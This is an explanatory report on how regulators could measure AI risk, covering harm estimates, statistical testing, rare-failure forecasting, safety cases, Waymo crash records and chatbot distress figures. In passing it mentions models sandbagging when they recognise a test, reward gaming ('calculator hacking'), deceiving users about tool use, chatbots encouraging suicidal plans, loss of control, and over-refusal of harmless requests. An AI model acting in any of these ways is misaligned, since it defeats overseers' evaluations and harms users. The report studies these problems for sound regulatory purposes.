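Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm, because this holds across the whole range for the baseline, at every level of defence they tried, and even for a model that fails the network test. But the result depends on an assumption they did not vary, that AI increases the number of attempted attacks by 2% to 20%, depending on the type of attack. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities a regulator would have to measure than for setting a legal limit.

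### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and declined to give a figure. With cybercrime, analysts can check each part of the formula against observations such as reported attacks, recorded losses or a model's performance on a simulated network. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that effectively none have succeeded, so analysts can't check an estimate against past attacks. Nobody knows how many groups would try with AI help, how often they would succeed or how many people would die.

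An AI system that provides only knowledge may not increase the risk much. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the information it needs and a 1% chance of acquiring the practical skill, so its overall chance of success is 0.5%. A system that guaranteed the information would raise this only to 1%, while one that raised the chance of acquiring the skill to 10% would raise the overall chance to 5%.

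Most existing tests measure knowledge, and leading models have already reached the top scores on some of them. There is less evidence on whether models help people carry out a whole project. In a 2024 experiment for RAND, a research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between attack plans written with the AI models of the time and plans written with only the internet. In Anthropic's later trials, participants' written protocols scored 1.97 times as high with help from one model as without it, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognised the trial as a test.

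Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold might apply when experts estimate that AI has, for example, doubled the chance of a successful attack. A ratio alone doesn't set a risk target, because doubling a 1 in 10 million chance matters far less than doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance. Nobody can yet say which of those figures is closer to the actual chance.

Errors in the three parts of the formula also multiply. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that their estimate of each part is within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent, they can be 90% confident only that the product is within a factor of about 50. In the vaccine example, doubling the biology model's risk was enough to change the decision on whether to allow it.

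### Loss of control

Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human authority and causes harm, is harder still to estimate. Analysts of biological risk can at least study natural epidemics and the few attacks that have occurred. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that loss of control has no historical analogue, so analysts have no base rate to start from. Cybersecurity specialists share a standard list of the steps in an attack, but researchers have no equivalent for how people might lose control of an AI system.

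Anterola and colleagues also considered AI that automates AI research, which could produce new models faster than developers can learn to understand and control them. They judged that nobody could model the harm, so they based the threshold on the speed of improvement. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many tests.

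By this measure, Mythos had gained 16 points in 134 days over a model from November 2025, a rate of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, below the threshold. Outsiders could repeat this calculation if companies published their scores. But it would detect an acceleration only after it had happened, and nobody has shown that progress at four times the trend is safe.

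### How researchers turn judgment into numbers

When data are lacking, researchers ask experts. They usually break a danger into stages and ask each expert for the probability of each stage, with a range. Under the Delphi method, the experts then see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. For each stage, analysts turn the answers into a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

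Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask for risk estimates. People who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons give the most valid answers, but they are very rare. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find, though they may not know enough about a technical question. Some researchers have asked AI models to act as experts, which is cheap and can produce estimates close to those of human experts. But the human experts may be wrong too, and a regulator who used these estimates would be relying on AI to judge the dangers of AI.

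Human experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. If a law capped this risk at 1%, compliance would depend on which group's estimate the regulator used.

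Showing compliance with a ceiling also requires an upper bound on risk, but many risk models give something closer to a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. If the scenarios in a model add up to 60 expected deaths a year, a company with a ceiling of 100 hasn't shown that it complies, because the missing scenarios might add another 50.

Most models also assume that the chances of success at different stages are unrelated. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be good at all three stages of an attack, with a 90% chance of success at each, or bad at all three, with a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 36.5%, almost three times as high. A type of diagram called a Bayesian network can represent such connections, but it needs many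 more estimates, which the experts may be unable to supply.

Researchers can test parts of a risk model even when they cannot test the whole. For example, they can measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of a task and compare the result with the experts' estimate. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models' estimates of total damage differ, the same safeguard might prevent the most damage in each. A regulator could then decide which safeguard to demand first but still would not know whether a company's expected harm was below a ceiling.

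### Marginal and absolute risk

The cybercrime estimate measures marginal risk, using a world without AI as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use many other baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. For biological weapons, OpenAI's 2025 policy compared the help a model gives with what people could do using the tools available in 2021.

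Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the public can already use one model like Mythos, and a second company releases an equally capable one. The second model also adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm compared with a world without AI, but it may add almost nothing to the harm that already exists, because criminals already have the first. A regulator that compares both models with a world without AI may therefore count the same crimes twice, while using the world as it is as the baseline lets every company after the first release its model freely.

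Absolute risk is the total from all sources. A limit on marginal risk does not control it, because "risk creep" can raise the total even when every company obeys the limit. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

The public bears the absolute risk, but no single company controls it. It may be best for a government to monitor the total risk and judge each company against a fixed baseline. That baseline gets harder to measure over time. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will have fewer chances to observe attacks that did not involve it.

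### An upper bound, an abstention or a silent zero

Suppose a company admits only vetted customers and reports $0.32 billion a year in expected harm from cybercrime. It has no figures for biological weapons or loss of control, so it leaves those lines blank. If it then adds up the column, it treats both unknown risks as zero and gets a total of $0.32 billion, which is below a $1 billion ceiling.

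*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is ready for use, would forbid this. It would require a company to record residual risk as an upper bound or state that it cannot give one. The company in the example would have to write "unresolved" for biological weapons and loss of control, so it would have no total to compare with the ceiling. The $0.32 billion figure for cybercrime would not count as an upper bound either, because it is a central estimate that depends on an untested assumption about vetting.

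Under Srivastava's rules, a company may not fully deploy a system while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It may offer limited access only if it has evidence that a safeguard outside the model prevents that harm from reaching people. An unresolved claim therefore works much like a ban until the company produces evidence. American law similarly requires companies to prove that food additives are safe.

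Srivastava also requires companies to examine at least one severe but plausible scenario for each such harm, even if no one can estimate its probability. This helps when fat tails make an average misleading. The owner of the biology model would have to consider a scenario with 10 million deaths, even though the model's expected toll is only 100 deaths a year. Companies also could not assume that safeguards fail independently. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, the company would have to allow for both failing at once 10% of the time.

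Nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions, and Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. An upper bound based on expert judgment also depends on which experts are chosen. Even so, the rule against silent zeros adds little burden, and it would stop companies from appearing safer because they had measured less.

### Whether a ban is easier to verify

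A regulator could not use crime figures to enforce a $1 billion ceiling on the harm from a model. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, and the high end of the baseline's range is ten times the low end. Even an extra $67.9 billion would be hard to distinguish from estimation error, and it is often unclear from attack records whether AI played a part. The regulator would instead have to audit the company's calculation, including assumptions that nobody can check.

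A ban on publishing a model's weights is far easier to verify than a rule that allows only vetted customers, because anyone can see whether the weights are online. An inspector can also check a ban on public access by trying to open an account. To enforce the vetting rule, the inspector would have to test the identity checks, look for shared or stolen accounts, and find out how often users get past the filters.

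Limits on a model's abilities fall in between. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring every company to add safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards under its own policy. Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, whereas a common threshold would have applied to both models.

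The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky run. But with the type of interval it uses, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. The proposal is therefore a zero-tolerance rule for completed attacks, which makes a violation easy to prove. As with food samples, ten clean results prove much less than one violation does, and a model that fails within the fixed budget may succeed with a larger one.

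Bans on a release method and limits on an ability measured by a fixed test are therefore easier to verify than a ceiling on harm. They can still miss much of the harm. For example, the model that fails the network test adds $50 billion a year in harm through low-skill crime. They can also cause harm, since restricting a model keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses. Estimates of expected harm can help legislators decide where a ban is worthwhile, provided the difference between the options is much larger than the likely error.

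The estimated gap in expected harm between public and vetted access is about 200-fold for cybercrime, so audits could justify restricting access even if they confirmed only part of that gap. There is no comparable estimate for the biology model. A regulator could verify that only registered laboratories used it, but would have to impose that restriction without knowing how much it reduced the risk.

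## What testing before release can establish

Many estimates of expected harm from AI rest on assumptions that nobody can check. Tests of the finished system provide firmer evidence, but they can directly measure only failures common enough to occur during testing.

### The cost of proving a low failure rate

To show that the AI assistant gives a fatal answer in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, testers need about 30 million test conversations with no fatal answers, by the rule of three. If they find one fatal answer, they need about 47 million conversations in total.

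A system has to be far safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the assistant gave a fatal answer in 1 of every 20 million conversations, half the permitted rate, it would still fail the 30-million-conversation test 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 300 million.

A large AI company could afford to run 30 million test conversations, but judging them is harder. Nobody dies in a test, so someone has to decide which answers could have killed a real user. A doctor who spent five minutes on each transcript would need about 1,250 working years to review them all, so companies use AI models as graders. A grader that wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

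Testing a single machine for long enough to confirm that it meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit would take about 340,000 years. Software is easy to copy, so a company could instead run a million copies of an AI system for about four months. The copies would need inputs as varied as those in real use, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the system significantly.

### Why testing alone falls short

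In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for T hours without failing. The observer should give it a T/(T + t) chance of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

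Other evidence, such as a developer's track record, is of limited help. If a company's development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, far from the near-certainty that a flight-control system needs. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test raises confidence only modestly. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

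Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the system for another long period without errors.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed to fail on only 1 in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. The paper allows one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the wait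 falls to about 16 months.

Some AI systems may fit this exception. Testers could run a program that approves one chemical shipment a day through centuries' worth of decisions in a few hours, if they had enough realistic cases and knew the right answer to each. The exception does not cover the biology model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, because that chance also depends on who uses the model and what they do with its answers.

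According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

### A certificate for a permitted failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing AI regulation on statistical testing, with certification in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as the amount of glare a car's camera must handle. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the limit.

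This is a numerical risk target set by the authority, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves that choice to the developer. The authority would have to defend its choice in public, and an outside laboratory could repeat the test without seeing the system's code.

The test uses a tool called RoMA, which is designed to estimate failure rates too low to establish by the rule of three. Suppose a car's AI correctly recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. RoMA makes, say, 1,000 slightly altered copies of the photograph and records the AI's confidence score for the most plausible wrong answer on each. If the AI gets all 1,000 right, counting alone can only rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000. But suppose the wrong-answer scores average 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the AI would make a mistake if a score reached 50%, which is five standard deviations above the average. If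 the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 3.5 million.

RoMA's estimate depends on the scores fitting a bell curve. The method checks whether they do and, if not, tries to transform them to fit. However, 1,000 scores provide little evidence about the curve's shape at one-in-a-million extremes. Levy and Perl report that the scores often fail the check when the test adds random typing errors to a language model's input. When the scores fail, the authority could certify the system for a narrower range of conditions or require an exhaustive count, which is impractical for large models.

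Levy and two colleagues compared RoMA with exact counts in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025). On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons, the two methods' results differed by less than 1%. RoMA took minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks.

An error of one percentage point is good accuracy for a system that fails a few percent of the time, but it does not validate the tool for very rare failures. That error is 10 million times as large as a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the hourly limit Levy and Perl use in their example of an automatic braking system. Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real braking system.

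To cover a whole category, such as all pedestrians, the method averages the results from many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl note that a formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of photographs in advance, but they do not calculate it. Even if the limit of 1 in a billion applied to each photograph instead of each hour, certifying it at 99% confidence would take more than 2 quintillion photographs. A limit of 1 in 100 would take about 23,000 if the measured failure rate were close to zero. The method is therefore much better suited to everyday errors than to catastrophes.

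The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks, because RoMA models failures as random accidents. The certificate no longer applies if real conditions differ from the tested ones.

### When a model has to be right every time

A legal limit on failures also has to specify whether the system must be right usually or always. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

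The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but they got 16 right in a row on an average of only 86% of the groups. All five would meet a rule requiring 95% accuracy on a single try, but none would meet one requiring 16 correct answers in a row on 95% of the groups, since the highest score was 92%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. A model that failed a group usually had trouble with only one of its four versions. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from testing new versions of a question than from repeating one version.

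Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. Littlewood and Strigini similarly described how programs that separate teams wrote for the same task tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A company that uses one AI model to check another therefore can't assume that the two models' errors are independent.

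These scores do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. They also keep about 80% of the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. A regulator would have to protect its own tests in the same way.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

One way to learn more from each test is to estimate the probability that a request will produce a dangerous answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A request that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 then counts as a small risk rather than none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest requests in a small sample and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest request in a much larger sample would be.

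Researchers used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A tenfold error is still large for a legal limit. One billion conversations is also about 11,000 times as many as the researchers could check. The method assumes that real users send the same mix of requests as the testers and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

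*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ruling out such a rate by counting would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The tester needs access to the model's internals, so a regulator would need the company's cooperation.

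Both methods estimate how a model responds to requests that the researchers chose. OpenAI has tried to predict what happens with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers checked their forecasts by using the same grader on real conversations.

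Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The forecasts were more useful when behaviour changed. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

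The new model rarely recognised that it was being tested in the simulation, which is another advantage over ordinary tests. But the researchers expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and the assistant's fatal answers are 300 times rarer than that.

A regulator could require companies to publish such forecasts before release and compare them with the results afterwards. Companies whose forecasts were repeatedly too optimistic would have to leave a larger safety margin. Outsiders could run a weaker version of the test, because Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave informative forecasts.

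Testers also want to see what rare misbehaviour looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of building a system that generates realistic examples of it. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling the original model until it produces real examples, then training on them. For the rarest behaviours, the hardest step is finding the first examples.

### Why attackers defeat random sampling

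An ordinary user who gets a safe answer usually moves on, but an attacker can keep trying. Angell and colleagues measured how much this matters on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests that included no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
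| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try, but Qwen does better after 10,000 tries. Larger commercial models may behave differently, and companies can block accounts that keep making dangerous requests. Still, a model's reported rate of harmful answers means little unless the tester also reports the number of tries.

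Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker can search for the wording that works best, and a random sample of ordinary conversations may not contain it.

A regulator could hire testers to search for failures as attackers do. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that it cannot show how probable the failure is, because the testers deliberately choose the requests most likely to succeed.

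Eshra and colleagues instead generate prompts at random by a fixed method and estimate the probability of a severe failure in steps. If 10% of prompts produce a very long answer, 10% of those produce an extremely long one, and 10% of those produce one long enough to waste serious computing power, the probability of the worst case is 1 in 1,000. They could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 tests. However, they found that the estimates varied considerably with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

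A risk target for misuse has to state how hard testers must try to defeat the system. For example, a law could require that a team of ten experts with a month and a fixed computing budget find no way to obtain instructions for making a pathogen. A regulator could hire such a team to check compliance. The test would not measure the probability of an attack, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed. But if a zero-tolerance rule stated no level of effort, almost any company could be in violation, since enough attempts will eventually defeat many systems. Whether a regulator found the violation would depend mostly on how long it looked.

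### What a zero-failure rule costs in refusals

A company can reduce dangerous answers by refusing more requests, but some of those requests will be harmless. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, safety measures blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to the easy questions, 1.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's, and 0.6% of the newer Claude Fable 5.2's. The researchers found no refusals by the OpenAI and Google models. Without its refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have answered correctly 16 times in a row on 67.4% of the groups instead of 63.0%.

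These rates come from an unusual set of questions, and a few of those questions drew most of the refusals. The researchers also did not test whether the same safeguards stopped dangerous requests. The figures show that current models refuse some harmless requests, but not how many such refusals a stricter law would cause.

Suppose the owner eliminates all 100 deaths a year by adding a filter that wrongly blocks 1.6% of the assistant's 1 billion conversations, so that users lose 16 million legitimate answers. At $10 million a death, the filter prevents $1 billion of harm, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if the average refusal cost users less than $62.50 (ignoring the cost of the filter itself). At ALARP's strictest ratio of 10, the owner would have to add the filter even if the average refusal cost nearly $625. A zero-tolerance rule would require the filter, or something equally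 effective, whatever the refusals cost.

Refusals can also cause deaths. If 1 in every 160,000 blocked users died because the assistant withheld sound medical advice, the filter would cause as many deaths as it prevented. A rule based only on deaths from bad answers would leave these out, so regulators who test for dangerous answers should also test for needless refusals.

### Using a safety case to show ALARP

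No single test can show whether a system is safe enough, so a developer could combine its evidence in a safety case, like those British nuclear operators have formally submitted since 1965. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how a safety case for advanced AI could work. The developer lists the ways the system could cause harm, eliminates those it can, makes the rest less likely or less severe, and records the residual risk. A named person or organisation decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. For weapons of mass destruction, for instance, a developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and explain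 why it accepts the risk that remains.

To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the assistant's safety case would include tests of the basic filter, an estimate of how many deaths it prevents, and the reasons for rejecting the enhanced and maximal filters. An inspector could check the prices and repeat the tests.

Measured failure rates strengthen this argument. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that a company may miss chances to reduce risk if it could measure its software's reliability but only follows a standard that doesn't require it to. He accepted that such measurements will not be practical for every system.

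Feakins and colleagues support AI safety cases but think much of the current work on them relies too heavily on tests of the finished model. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because they passed the final tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data and what the company will do after release.

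According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more broadly that writing a safety case could harm developers' reasoning, and he thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a serious concern, because a company that has to argue that its product is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when the document merely justifies a decision the company has already made. Bowen and colleagues also complained that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers preparing a proper safety case collect evidence about risks from the start and keep the case under review until the system is retired.

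Their reply describes good practice, but someone has to enforce it. A regulator could require developers to include failed tests, give outside experts time to attack the argument, and reopen the case after an incident. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand for robots that keep learning after release. They argue that developers cannot prevent every incident, so the residual risk must be limited and justified, and the assessment must remain open to change.

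ALARP is harder to apply when the possible harm is enormous. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of human extinction might seem to carry infinite severity. They suggest the gross disproportion test eases this problem, but that test cannot weigh an infinite harm any more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis can. The developer would still have to put a finite value on the worst outcome and estimate its probability. For the biology model, testing could show how often its safeguards fail under a given amount of effort, but the rest of the estimate would depend on expert judgment.

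## The record of AI systems in public use

Once an AI system is in public use, regulators can count what goes wrong instead of predicting it. For driverless cars, they can also divide the count by the distance driven to get a rate. For chatbots and image generators, usually only the company can calculate a rate.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, so the robotaxis had 82% fewer. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

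A federal order requires Waymo to report every crash in which an airbag inflates or anyone claims an injury. To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers used police records and official mileage figures from the counties where its robotaxis operate. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. They also raised the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The Waymo and human figures both include crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to people outside the car. Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

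Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figure includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, but when researchers compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check on Waymo's results without mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at intersections, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total. The mix of crash types fits Waymo's results, but it cannot show how often the cars crash.

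Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. If a bad update made the cars crash five times as often over the latest 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. A regulator who watched only that figure could easily miss the problem.

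Deaths are too rare for Waymo to publish a separate result for them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. This is the rule of three applied to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Even 275 million miles looked out of reach at the time, because a fleet of 100 test cars would have needed more than 12 years of non-stop driving to cover them. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but it can draw firm conclusions only about injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

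The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The 82% figure therefore provides little evidence about the roads that prompted Waymo's dispute with California.

### Why California acted when nobody was hurt

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating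 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo had already tried to keep its cars out of construction zones. After 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update and kept them off freeways (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Some of the cars had driven past signs that a ramp was closed (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the DMV found that cars were still entering construction zones.

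A regulator who looked only at injuries would have had little reason to act. The ban may even cause injuries if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. On surface streets, every million miles shifted from Waymo to human drivers would add about three injury crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer.

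The case for acting on a few events is that the cars share software. If one Waymo drives into a construction site, thousands of others may have the same fault, whereas one person's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. Suppose a software fault would make cars enter half the closures they meet, compared with 1 in 10,000 without it, and a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the software has this fault. If an inspector then watches a car approach a closure and drive in, that probability rises to 98%.

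That calculation assumes the inspector watched one encounter. If the fleet had correctly avoided 10,000 other closures, a single entry would be roughly what a regulator should expect from sound software. But three cars entering one closure would be hard to explain by chance, especially after a recall meant to fix the problem. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance, because it may have depended on where the road workers happened to be standing.

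California's response was narrower than zero tolerance. Waymo's cars can still use surface streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. They can return to freeways when Waymo shows that they detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV could check this by staging closures. By the rule of three, 300 varied closures without an entry would suggest that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 100. If the fleet met 10,000 closures a year, that could still mean up to 100 entries, so the DMV might want to test many more closures.

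California is stricter about emergencies. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*, local officials can declare a temporary restricted zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Inspectors can prove a violation from a car's location records without estimating risk, but the penalty still depends on the circumstances.

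### Small rates among 900 million users

Chatbot companies have no equivalent of crashes per mile. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The table applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

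| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The rates are also uncertain, because small detection errors can greatly distort the measured rate of something rare. Suppose 0.1% of users express suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.19%, almost double the true one. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in such conversations also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

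ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have persuaded some of them to seek help. To estimate the harm, a regulator would need to know how often ChatGPT answers them badly and what they do next. If 1% of the 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a dangerous answer, that would be 13,500 people a week. OpenAI estimates that an update led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. A reduction of that size would lower the 13,500 to about 4,700. A regulator with a risk target might consider that good progress, but a zero-tolerance standard would still treat each of the 4,700 weekly cases as a violation.

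OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the company chose unusually difficult conversations, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Chat logs from users who say a chatbot harmed them show real conversations, but these users are not a random sample. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found many cases in such logs where chatbots encouraged or assisted suicidal or violent plans, although they often discouraged them too.

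Anthropic's broader study of its own chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude endorsed a belief that people were persecuting the user. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the hypothetical assistant's 1 billion conversations a year would include 1 million of this kind.

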